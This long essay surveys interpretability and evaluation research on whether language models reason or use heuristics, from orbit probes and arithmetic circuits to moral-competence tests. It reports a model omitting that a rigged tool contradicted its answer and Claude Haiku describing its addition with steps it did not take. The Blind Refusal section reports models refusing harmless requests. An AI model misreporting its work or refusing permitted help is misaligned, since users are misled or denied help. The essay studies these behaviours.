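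That explanation works for the test on our own solar system but not for the five formulas, which came from a model retrained on 9,000 systems with a wide range of star masses. The linear probe also didn't recover the whole law. The formula fitted to its estimates contains 1/r², but it adds this to a leftover term instead of multiplying it by the two masses.

As the work on "causal tongue-tie" suggested, a model's activations can contain information that the model doesn't use. Internò and colleagues show that the orbit model's activations contain much of the information needed to work out the force, but they don't show that the model uses it to predict orbits. The inductive bias probe tests whether the model uses the state when it learns something new, and a model could fail that test even if its activations contain the information.

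Othello is a clearer example. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers read the board from a model's activations. When they altered the activations to represent a different board, the model's choice of moves changed. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and report recovering the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. These were not the networks that Vafa and colleagues tested, but they show that a model can represent the board and use it to choose moves, a possibility that a low score on the inductive bias probe can't rule out.

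Further training can also make a model seem to have learned more beforehand than it had. Internò and colleagues studied a second model, which predicted the explosions of stars poorly. A linear probe found little information in it about the explosions' energy, with a correlation of about 0.2. Retraining the whole model raised the correlation to 0.71, apparently by teaching it the task rather than revealing what it had already learned.

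*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) found that after a language model was trained on some facts, it also got a few others right that were not in the new data, mostly ones for which it already had weak associations. Success on untrained examples is therefore better evidence that a model already had some knowledge than failure is that it had none.

Some tests avoid retraining. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied models that predict how an environment will change after an action. They checked whether each model's internal prediction of the next state matched the internal state it produced after observing the actual outcome. None of the models solved its task by faithfully modelling the environment. Their result concerns other models, but it shows that the gap between good performance and a correct model of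 the world can occur without retraining.

### A model that did compute the force

Changing the model's design can produce something much closer to Newton's law. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) first examined how the original model represents position. It divides each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treats each as a separate token, so at the start of training neighbouring intervals are no more alike than distant ones. In the published model, a linear readout of the tokens recovered the coordinates only roughly, with an R² of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Liu and colleagues argue that a model can't compute gravity without accurate distances. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model must have handled distances well enough to predict positions very accurately.

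They replaced the tokens with ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the model could see. Two are enough for a Newtonian prediction:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Gravity accelerates the planet away from a straight line, so a model given only two positions has to compute something equivalent to the force. A model given 100 positions can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. The figures below show how well a linear readout recovered each kind of quantity from the models' activations.

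| Positions visible | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The model given more past positions was more like Kepler, and the one given fewer was more like Newton. The first model also predicted orbits more accurately, because noise in any one position affects it less. Someone choosing between them by accuracy would therefore pick the model without a precise representation of the force.

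This also shows that a model can fail a test for Newton's law even if it has done more than memorize paths. An ellipse correctly and compactly describes how a single planet moves, but it doesn't help answer questions about forces or predict what would happen if a second star came near.

Liu and colleagues made their task simpler than the original. The star never moved and always had the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position and the model did not need to learn how mass affects it. They also chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's laws. Since they read the force from the activations instead of training the model on new tasks, it is unclear whether their Newtonian model would pass the inductive bias probe.

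Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, did test models on learning about force. They kept the tokens but described each planet's position relative to its star, and trained the model to predict how its representation of the planet would change from one moment to the next. They then retrained it with 25 examples of the force on each orbit. They scored the direction of each predicted force from 1 (exactly right) to −1 (exactly opposite), with 0 meaning at right angles to the true force.

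| Test | Original design | Changed design |
|---|---|---|
| Planets of our solar system | 0.337 | 0.544 |
| More elongated orbits | 0.308 | 0.508 |
| Star with twice the mass | 0.271 | 0.413 |

The changes helped, but the improved model was still bad at predicting the direction of the force. Its score of 0.544 corresponds to an error of about 57 degrees. This is the easier part of the problem because gravity always pulls a planet towards its star, so the direction depends only on where the two bodies are, not on their masses or the inverse-square law. The force results come from a single training run of each design. Another design in the same study predicted orbits more accurately but did worse on the direction of the force.

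### What a transfer test needs

Kepler's and Newton's methods give nearly the same answer to every question about where a lone planet will go next, so rewording such questions or changing the size of the orbit won't show which method a model uses. A new task, such as predicting the force on the planet, can show this, because the force is easy to work out from the state Newton's method uses and hard to work out from the shape of a curve. Contamination is also less of a problem, because the tester can make up the labels for the new task after the model's original training.

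The tester needs access to the model's weights and has to retrain the model many times. The orbit probe used 100 retrained copies. Outsiders usually can't do this, but companies can with their own models, as in experiments on whether training on the reasons for moral advice transfers to new situations.

The tester also has to know the true state. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their probe can show that a model doesn't extrapolate from Newton's state, but finding out what the model uses instead takes further guesses, such as the one about legal moves in Othello. With everyday advice, people can seldom write down the full state.

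For a simple rule, a tester without access to a model's weights could put a small transfer test in the prompt. The prompt could give ethanol and acetone the made-up label "blue", and sunflower oil and candle wax the label "green". The first two mix with water and boil at low temperatures, while the other two do neither. A model that groups fuels by how their fires respond to water should label octanol "green", although its name resembles ethanol's. Several other groupings fit these four examples, so the tester would need many sets of fuels and labels to learn much from the answers.

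## How a model adds, and how it says it adds

Schools teach children to add 36 and 59 in columns. The child adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9. A language model that answers "95" might follow the same method. It might instead have memorized the sum, or it might combine several shortcuts that each narrow the answer down. All of these give the same answer, but people know each step of the school method, so they can look for those steps in the model's activations.

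### Finding the parts that do the sum

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) searched four open models for the circuit that does arithmetic. They focused on Llama 3 8B and gave it bare arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =".

To find out whether a component mattered, they recorded its activation on an unrelated sum, such as "21 + 17 =", whose answer is 38. They then ran "226 − 68 =" again with the recorded activation in place of the component's own. If the answer depends on information in that component, the swap should make 158 less likely and 38 more likely. With P for a probability before the swap and P′ for the same probability after it, they measured

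effect = ½ × [(P′(38) − P(38)) ÷ P(38) + (P(158) − P′(158)) ÷ P′(158)]

Only a few attention heads, which move information between tokens, had a large effect. They copied the two numbers and the minus sign to the last position in the prompt, where neurons in the second half of the model raised the probability of the right answer. A neuron is a single unit whose activation is one number. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to get the sums right. When the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations, the circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance by their measure.

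### A bag of heuristics

The researchers then plotted which arithmetic problems made each neuron active. One neuron responded to subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and it raised the probability of numbers in that range. Others responded to a feature of just one of the numbers in the problem, such as whether it was even. The researchers could sort 91% of the important neurons into patterns like these.

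Each pattern is a heuristic. None of them gives the answer alone, but several together can. These rules are invented, but they show how that could work for 226 − 68:

| Rule | Numbers that fit all the rules so far |
|---|---|
| The answer is between 150 and 180 | 31 numbers |
| Both numbers are even, so the answer is even | 16 numbers |
| A number ending in 6 minus a smaller one ending in 8 ends in 8 | 158, 168, 178 |
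| The answer is roughly 230 − 70 = 160 | 158 |

Each of the model's neurons adds a little to the scores of the numbers that fit its pattern, and the right answer usually ends up with the highest total. Unlike in the table, no numbers are crossed out in order.

To test this, Nikankin and colleagues turned off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on sums the heuristic applied to, and by less on other sums. The remaining heuristics could often make up for the missing one. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, turning off 25 neurons per layer whose heuristics applied to a given sum brought accuracy close to zero. Turning off the same number of other important neurons, chosen at random, reduced accuracy much less.

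These results count against pure memorization, because a neuron for answers between 150 and 180 helps with about 26,000 subtractions of numbers up to 1,000. They also count against the school method, which works one column at a time and never fails if followed correctly. Llama 3 8B got some sums wrong. On average, more heuristics applied to those sums than to the ones it got right, but their combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker.

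The 91% figure depends on the researchers' own list of patterns and on how closely they required a neuron to match one. The models also read each number as a single token, while the school method needs separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that a model reading one digit at a time might add differently.

Heuristics like these would help explain why GPT-4 did so much worse at addition in base nine. The rule "seven plus five ends in two" is right in base ten, but in base nine the sum ends in three. Wu and colleagues didn't look inside GPT-4, so this is only a possible explanation.

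### Two paths to 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, computes 36 + 59. They work at Anthropic, which develops Claude and so has access to its internals.

Single neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The team therefore used a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe in *Circuit Tracing*. The team trained a replacement model, which approximates Haiku but uses 30 million features in place of many of its neurons. A feature usually responds to something more specific, such as a number ending in 9. The team could then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others as the model produced its answer.

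The graph for 36 + 59 had two main paths:

| Path | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate | The second number is near 57; add something near 36 to something near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | One number ends in 6 and the other in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. This method doesn't require carrying a digit, and the estimate can be rough because any value between 90 and 100 would lead to the same answer.

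Haiku also used the last-digit path in texts that contain no sums, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume appeared in 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded. The feature for "6 plus 9" was active as Haiku predicted the year, and when the researchers swapped it for the feature for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. Haiku had memorized that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5, as people do, but it could apply this in an unfamiliar setting.

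### What Haiku said it had done

When asked how it had got 95, Haiku answered that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is a correct way to add, but a poor explanation of what Haiku did, because the graph contained the two paths above and no sign of carrying. The answer was partly right, since Haiku did look up 6 plus 9.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. Its training text contains many descriptions of the school method, which it can imitate. The text doesn't describe how a model should add internally, so training had to shape that method through trial and error.

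Right answers don't reveal the mismatch between how a model adds and how it says it adds, but errors might. When the correct answer is 95, someone who forgets to carry gets 85, never 105. They can't make that mistake on 31 + 42, where there is nothing to carry. A model with a bad estimate could be ten too high or ten too low on either sum. If the model made enough of these errors, a tester could check its explanation by counting them.

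Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes a similar contrast in written reasoning. On a problem requiring the square root of 0.64, Claude's written steps matched internal features for the square root of 64. On one requiring the cosine of a large number, Claude wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead there. Finding no trace of a calculation is weaker evidence than finding the backward steps, because the method may miss a calculation that happened.

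### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorized this from a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. The attribution graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". It also showed a shortcut that didn't depend on the Texas step.

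A graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues tested this hypothesis by changing features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the features for naming a capital, and Haiku then named other state capitals. In a stricter test, they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a sentence about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

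This experiment applies a counterfactual probe inside the model. If Haiku had relied only on a stored sentence about Dallas, changing its representation of the state shouldn't have produced the new state's capital. The experiment shows that Haiku combined two facts, but both were memorized, and answering this question doesn't require understanding why either is true.

Combining facts is an achievement in itself, because models often fail to do it. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, trained six small models on facts new to them. For example, a model learned that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in embryos and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The models correctly answered at least 97% of questions about single facts, but only 5% to 18% of questions that required combining two, such as which drug targets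 genes expressed in embryos.

Dai and colleagues suspected that the models retrieved the first fact in the wrong layer. A model processes each token through a fixed sequence of layers, so a fact retrieved in a late layer may not be available to the earlier layers that would use it. To test this, they copied the model's representation of the question's subject from one layer to another, without adding any information. Accuracy rose by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2. On biomedical questions, one model's accuracy went from 11.4% to 54.2%. These figures are upper limits, because the researchers tried many pairs of layers and reported the best. Even so, the results suggest that failed retrieval during the computation may account for much of what Ma and colleagues saw when models could recite invented facts about a film director but not use them.

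### A diagnosis that the prompt doesn't mention

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Haiku a medical case. A woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. Asked which other symptom to check for, Haiku answered "visual disturbances".

This is a sensible question if the doctor suspects preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure. The word was not in the prompt, but features for preeclampsia were active. The pregnancy contributed most to them, followed by the blood pressure. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disease, a reasonable alternative, were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Haiku asked about loss of appetite instead, which fits gallbladder disease.

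So a diagnosis inside the model influenced its answer, not just a stored link between "pregnant" and "visual disturbances". But Haiku could still have memorized one link from the symptoms to preeclampsia and another from preeclampsia to visual disturbances. A tester would need to change a relevant finding, as Chen and colleagues did in *MedEinst*, to see whether the diagnosis changes when it should.

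The case was also a textbook one. In another case, a man had swollen ankles and was increasingly short of breath, and Haiku asked about chest pain. The answer could help distinguish heart failure from a blocked artery. But the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether Haiku was comparing the two conditions. They write that it seemed to use many heuristics in parallel, some more clinically sound than others.

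### How far to trust the tracing

Changing features in the original model is the main safeguard against a misleading graph. Lindsey and colleagues labeled the features before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results. They give most weight to changes in the model's answers, because some changes among the features result automatically from how they run the experiment.

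However, the changes researchers make are often larger than anything that happens naturally. In an experiment on opposites, they had to set the new features to six times their usual strength before Haiku gave a synonym instead. A change that large might work through a route the model doesn't normally use. Some experiments also failed. For example, activating features for unfamiliar names didn't make Haiku decline to answer a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan.

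The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even there the graphs capture a small fraction of what the model does. Anthropic says that understanding a graph takes a few hours, even for a prompt of tens of words. The examples therefore show that Haiku sometimes reasons through intermediate steps, but nobody can use them to estimate how often. The prompts that were hard to trace may involve messier mechanisms.

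### When two answers compete

A model may have more than one answer available at once. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic team describes some examples in Claude Opus 4.6. They used a natural-language autoencoder, which consists of two further copies of the model. One copy receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The team trained them together to reduce the difference:

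error = average of ‖original activation − rebuilt activation‖²

A description has to preserve a lot of information for this to work. The autoencoders recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. But the error would be just as low if the two copies developed a private code, so a low error doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. The team kept them readable mainly by first training both copies on ordinary summaries of text.

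In one case, researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but they had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different answer. The descriptions suggested it had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was reading the problem, and they influenced the final answer more than a feature for the tool's "92" did.

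Opus 4.6 reasonably preferred 491 because it was correct, but its report would mislead a user into believing that the code had confirmed the answer. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the point where the model wrote the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had registered the conflict, not that it had planned to deceive.

In another case, Opus 4.6 kept giving a wrong answer, such as 48, although its written calculations repeatedly came to 24. The team suspected that it had memorized maths problems labelled with wrong answers, and they used the autoencoder to investigate. If they were right, a memorized answer was overriding correct reasoning, which would explain why recalculating didn't help. But the behaviour alone can't establish the cause, and the most direct check is to look for the mislabelled problems in the training data.

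The team did trace a similar oddity to training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred from slight cues that the user's first language wasn't English. The team then found training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language.

### Invented details

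The descriptions often contain false statements. For example, the autoencoder's description of a text about Korean history included a historical source that wasn't in the text. Claims about the general theme were more accurate than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. False claims matter most when they are about the model's reasoning, because nobody can check those against the text.

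The copy that writes the descriptions is a full language model, so it could also add inferences of its own. If an activation represents only "491", the description might add that the model prefers its own answer to the tool's, because that is plausible. This possibility is why the attribution graph was important in the case of the rigged tool. It also fits Karvonen and colleagues' finding that these descriptions didn't help observers predict the effects of editing a prompt.

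Editing a description offers another check. For a poem about a carrot and a starving rabbit, the team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and converted both versions back into activations. They pushed Opus 4.6 in the direction of the difference between them. This changed the rhyme as intended only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines made little sense.

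The method also takes a lot of compute because it generates about 500 tokens for each activation. Describing every token of a conversation longer than about ten thousand tokens is therefore impractical.

### One direction for recall and reasoning

It would be much cheaper to have a single number that shows whether a model is recalling or reasoning. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, report something close to this in four families of small models. They compared questions that need reasoning, such as "(5 + 2) × 3", with questions that need memory, such as the capital of the USA. For some of the questions, GPT-4o decided which kind they were. The direction is

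r = average activation on reasoning questions − average activation on memory questions

The further a question's activation lay in this direction, the more reasoning GPT-4o had judged it to need. The correlation was 0.84 for Llama 3 8B and 0.75 for Mistral 7B. The researchers then steered the models by adding a multiple of r to their activations as they answered. These are the accuracies before and after:

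| Model | Reasoning questions from MMLU-Pro | School maths problems (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.2% → 44.7% | 61.9% → 63.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.2% → 33.5% | 49.0% → 53.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11.3% → 16.5% | 11.5% → 12.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.8% → 21.7% | 35.1% → 36.2% |

Steering the opposite way generally improved answers to memory questions. It also harmed answers to maths problems with new numbers more than answers to the published originals. Hong and colleagues infer that the models had memorized some of the originals. Fascendini and colleagues found a similar pattern with riddles.

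One of their examples shows why the two ends of this direction don't correspond to cached answers and causal understanding. They asked Llama 3 8B how fast a sound travels through air if its frequency is four times as high. The model calculated a quarter of the original speed. After they steered it toward recall, it correctly answered that the speed stays the same, because speed depends on the medium and the temperature. They describe the first answer as overthinking. But in the second answer, the model identifies what the speed does and doesn't depend on, as Woodward requires of an explanation.

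In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) tested the idea on Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model, and also found a direction that separated reasoning questions from factual ones, with 99.75% accuracy on 400 questions. However, a classifier that saw only the words of the questions reached 96%. The direction may therefore reflect vocabulary and subject matter more than how the model finds its answers.

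Nabi then compared the model with a version that someone else had trained further on maths problems by reinforcement learning. In that version, a direction still separated the two kinds of question almost perfectly, but it differed from the original one. The average cosine similarity between the old and new directions was 0.45 (an angle of about 63 degrees), so a monitor built on the old direction might stop working after further training. Nabi didn't steer the model, so his results don't contradict the improvements that Hong and colleagues measured.

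In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) claim that recall and reasoning use partly separate circuits. They report that disabling one set of components lowered recall by 15% and barely affected reasoning, while disabling another did the reverse. But they used only 30 questions of each kind, so each drop amounts to about four or five questions. They also conclude that early layers handle recall and later layers handle reasoning, but two of the three layers they consistently classed as reasoning layers are near the start of the model.

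### Whether heuristics can amount to understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that one model can contain mechanisms of very different quality. They distinguish three tiers of understanding, each with its own kind of internal structure.

- *Conceptual understanding:* the model has a feature that connects different descriptions of the same thing. Claude 3 Sonnet had one for the Golden Gate Bridge, which responded to text in several languages and to pictures. When researchers raised it to ten times its maximum, the model answered that it was the bridge.
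- *State-of-the-world understanding:* the model connects features to represent facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco.
- *Principled understanding:* the model stops relying on separate memorized facts and uses a compact circuit that captures the principle behind them.

They describe grokking as evidence that models can move beyond memorization. In grokking, a model memorizes its training examples and much later suddenly begins to solve new ones. Its internal structure typically becomes simpler at the same time. Nikankin and colleagues cite small models, trained only on arithmetic, that learned a genuine algorithm for one kind of addition.

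Haiku's path from Dallas to Austin fits the second tier. Its method of addition is harder to place. The rule for 6 plus 9 is more general than any stored sum, but a collection of estimates and last digits isn't a compact principle. Beckmann and Queloz would say this is normal, because higher mechanisms work alongside heuristics instead of replacing them. They recommend asking which mechanisms handle a given task instead of asking whether language models in general understand.

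Someone could object that understanding is just a large enough set of heuristics. People also add using estimates and memorized sums, and Studdiford and Lupyan's results suggest that much of our everyday causal reasoning is pattern matching. If the heuristics gave the right answer to every question, including questions about altered cases, it would be hard to say what was missing. Hills's account also supports the objection, since it describes understanding as a set of abilities and leaves open what produces them.

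Heuristics have a limited range, though. The school method needs only the hundred sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying, and it works for numbers of any length. A neuron tuned to answers between 150 and 180 doesn't help with sums in the millions. Someone who knows why we carry at ten can also switch to carrying at nine, while a set of last-digit rules would need a new rule for nearly every case where the digits reach nine. But GPT-4 improved greatly in base nine after 16 worked examples, so its method can't have been completely fixed. The objection is therefore strongest for familiar questions and weakest for cause-changing variants, where a wrong answer could harm a user most.

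Researchers know far too little about a model's mechanisms to find out how far its heuristics reach by looking inside it. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that tracing the long written reasoning of modern models would require a better method, and perhaps help from AI in interpreting the results. Natural-language autoencoders are easier to read than attribution graphs, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the autoencoders can't yet show which algorithm a model follows. For now, altering the questions is a more practical way to find where a model's heuristics stop working.

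## Moral advice and training on reasons

Moral rules have reasons behind them, as the rule about burning oil does, so counterfactual probes work on moral advice too. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but most people make an exception for a surprise party. Whether the lie comes on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, uses these examples to explain *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, which Julia Haas and others at Google DeepMind and several universities published in *Nature* in February 2026.

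The roadmap distinguishes moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. A model with a cached answer about lying performs well until someone asks about a case the answer doesn't fit, such as a lie to keep a surprise party secret. A model may imitate moral reasoning without doing any, which Haas and others call the facsimile problem. Such imitation is easy because the training text contains the well-known dilemmas and much commentary on them.

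They recommend both adversarial and confirmatory tests. An adversarial test is meant to expose an imitator with an unfamiliar case where a familiar answer seems to fit. A confirmatory test is meant to provide evidence that the right considerations produce the answer. According to UAB Reporter, each question should have parts that a tester can swap, some morally relevant and some not. Testers should also vary the format, because models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they chose from a list or replied briefly in their own words.

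### A sperm donor in the family

One of the roadmap's adversarial cases involves artificial insemination. UAB Reporter summarizes it as "a father becoming his own half-brother", which is impossible. The actual case is presumably one where a man's father donates the sperm, which makes the man his child's half-brother.

The arrangement resembles incest, which will have been condemned many times in a model's training data. Incest is condemned partly because sex between relatives often involves abuse and damages families, and partly because related parents are more likely to carry the same harmful gene. Neither reason applies here, because nobody has sex with a relative and the child's genetic parents, the donor and his daughter-in-law, are unrelated.

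The genetic reason does apply if a woman's own father donates the sperm. At any point in the genome, the child receives one of the father's two copies directly. The copy from the mother came from her father half the time, and when it did, it is the same one half the time. The chance that the child has two copies of the same ancestral gene is therefore ½ × ½, or one in four. These invented answers show how a rote reply and a reasoned one might differ:

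| Case | Rote answer | Reasoned answer |
|---|---|---|
| A man's father donates sperm to the man's wife | This is incest, and the child may inherit a disease | The genetic parents are unrelated. Does anyone feel pressured, and what will the child be told? |
| The same, but the wife is a teacher | The same | The same |
| A woman's father donates sperm to her | This is incest, and the child may inherit a disease | The genetic parents are father and daughter, so the risk of inherited disease is high |

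The teacher case is a surface variant, and the last case is a cause-changing variant. A reasoned answer might still advise against the first arrangement, because a child could find it hard to have a grandfather who is also their genetic father. Since a rote answer may reach the same verdict, the tester has to look at the reasons given.

### What most tests leave out

Few tests do this. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models, and tallied what they examined.

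| What the paper examined | Papers out of 69 |
|---|---|
| The model's verdicts | 68 |
| Its justifications | 33 |
| The consistency of its verdicts | 28 |
| The quality of its reasoning | 27 |
| How it weighs the relevant facts | 23 |
| Whether it can adopt a different moral outlook on request | 13 |
| Whether it can tell when it needs more information | 3 |
| Whether its justification produced its verdict | 0 |

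The zero matters most for the facsimile problem. A justification is a self-explanation, and a tester who doesn't check whether it is faithful can't tell competence from a good imitation. There is some reason to doubt that these explanations are faithful. *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview by MINT Lab, the research group of Snoswell's co-authors, describes a study of 640 variants of the trolley problem, in which someone must choose who is hit by a runaway vehicle. Models appealed more to duties when reasoning before they answered and more to consequences when explaining their answers afterwards, so the reasons a model gives apparently depend partly on when it gives them.

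Three quarters of the papers scored verdicts against a reference answer, such as the majority view of paid volunteers. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral questions. They would ask whether a verdict falls within an acceptable range, whether the model can justify it, and whether similar cases get similar verdicts.

They also found that almost every paper used stories that had already been reduced to the morally important facts. They liken this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%, though the figure is rhetorical. In one published story, Emma, a technology reviewer, finds that a company's product is poor and could harm users. The question is whether she should criticize it in public or stay silent to keep her relationship with the company. The words "harm" and "relationship" identify what is at stake, and the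 question lists the options.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, list five ways this happens. Writers keep only facts with obvious moral weight, describe them in loaded words such as "steal", frame the story as a dilemma, and cut distracting details. Readers also assume that whatever a writer mentions must matter.

This invented version of Emma's story leaves out that help. Emma filmed her review of a white phone charger on Thursday, in the kitchen because the light was better. The company also sends her a new phone every spring. After an hour the charger had left a brown mark on the worktop. What should she say in the review? To answer well, a model has to recognize that the mark suggests a fire risk and that the free phones give Emma a reason to play it down.

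### Finding the relevant facts

In the conference version of the same paper, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) report two experiments on whether models can do this. Six models and a group of ordinary people each analysed 12 published stories like the original one about Emma. They listed the morally relevant facts, weighted them, gave reasons, drew a conclusion and named any further information they would want. Another 590 people then compared the analyses in pairs, without being told which came from a model.

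The second experiment used 12 new stories that no model could have seen in training. The researchers removed morally loaded language and left the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. They also added a group of professional philosophers, and 586 new judges compared the results.

From the judges' choices, the researchers estimated a strength β for each model, with ordinary people set at zero. The chance that a judge prefers the model's analysis to the human one is

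P(model preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β))

For GPT-4o on the published stories, β was 0.33, which converts to 58%. The table converts the other estimates for the first task, which was picking out the relevant facts. A dash means no statistically significant difference from people.

| Model | Published stories | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
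| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

On the published stories, no model did significantly worse than people at any of the five tasks. On the new stories, three models did worse at finding the relevant facts, and two of those also did worse at weighting them. The models were about as good as people at attaching reasons to the facts they found and at reaching a conclusion. Kilov and colleagues conclude that standard tests overestimate moral competence because they leave out the difficult first step.

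The reversal is real but modest, and its cause is unclear. Unlike the old stories, the new ones were unpublished, and they also used more neutral language and contained more clutter. Nobody tested the same story with and without the clutter. GPT-4o also helped edit the new stories, which may have given it an advantage over the other models.

The comparison also favored the human answers, because the researchers chose the best of several people's answers for each story but took the first answer each model gave. The judges were not very consistent with each other. On average, 73% of them agreed with the majority about a given pair of analyses of the new stories. If they had chosen at random, the figure would have been a little over 60%, because random votes in a small group usually favor one side.

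### A thousand cases with added noise

Much of the same team has since revised its conclusion. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on clean and cluttered versions of 1,000 generated stories. The clutter was an emotional anecdote placed before the story, irrelevant details within it, or an unrelated chat.

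The researchers compared each model's list of relevant facts for the clean story with its list for the cluttered one, rather than asking people to judge the answers. They converted both lists into embeddings, which are sets of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were. Clutter often changed how many facts a model listed, but the similarity stayed above the researchers' threshold for all eight models. Seth Lazar, a philosopher who worked on both studies, reports in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that the clutter did cause a much smaller model to fail, so the test can detect a failure.

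This experiment is better in one respect because each story serves as its own control. But the altered stories all differ from the originals only on the surface, so a model that listed "honesty, harm and fairness" for every story would pass. The method also relies on earlier comparisons with people for its assumption that models find the right facts in the clean versions.

The two studies may not conflict. The 2025 study removed morally loaded words, whereas the 2026 study scored stories by their vocabulary and preferred those with the clearest moral language. Newer models may be better at noticing what matters, or they may be good at ignoring irrelevant details as long as words like "betrayed" still mark the important facts. Removing those words from the 1,000 stories would help show which explanation is right.

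Lazar also describes *Blind Refusal*, a test he wrote with Cameron Pattison and Lorenzo Manuali that uses cause-changing variants. Users asked models for help getting around a rule. In some cases, helping would have harmed nobody, and either the rule was absurd or unjust or the user had a good claim to an exception. In the control cases, refusing was clearly right. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in both sets of cases. xAI's Grok models helped with most requests, including many of the harmful ones. Claude and Gemini models distinguished the cases better, though they too refused some harmless requests.

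A model that always refuses and one that always helps both ignore the reason for the rule. Lazar attributes this to how companies train the models rather than to a lack of ability. That is plausible, because the same models can often explain what is wrong with a rule. Similarly, the models in the Chinese law study could state when the old law applied without applying it.

### Whether people would pass

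People might fail these tests as well. The philosophers in the 2026 experiment did no better than the ordinary people on any of the five tasks, although the judges may have been unable to recognize expertise. MINT Lab's overview also describes a comparison of people's and models' general values with their judgements of particular cases. The values accounted for between 17% and 38% of the variation in people's judgements, compared with between 1% and 10% for GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. The values people professed therefore also left most of the variation in their judgements unexplained.

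Lazar considers the objection that researchers hold AI to a higher standard than people, who are seldom coherent. He replies that other things keep people's inconsistency in check, including institutions that hold them to account and neighbours who object. He adds that we shouldn't limit our ambitions for AI to what humans can do. He thinks the best models already reason about individual moral cases better than the average person. Joshua May, who co-wrote the roadmap, told UAB Reporter that he doesn't think current systems have moral competence, though future ones might.

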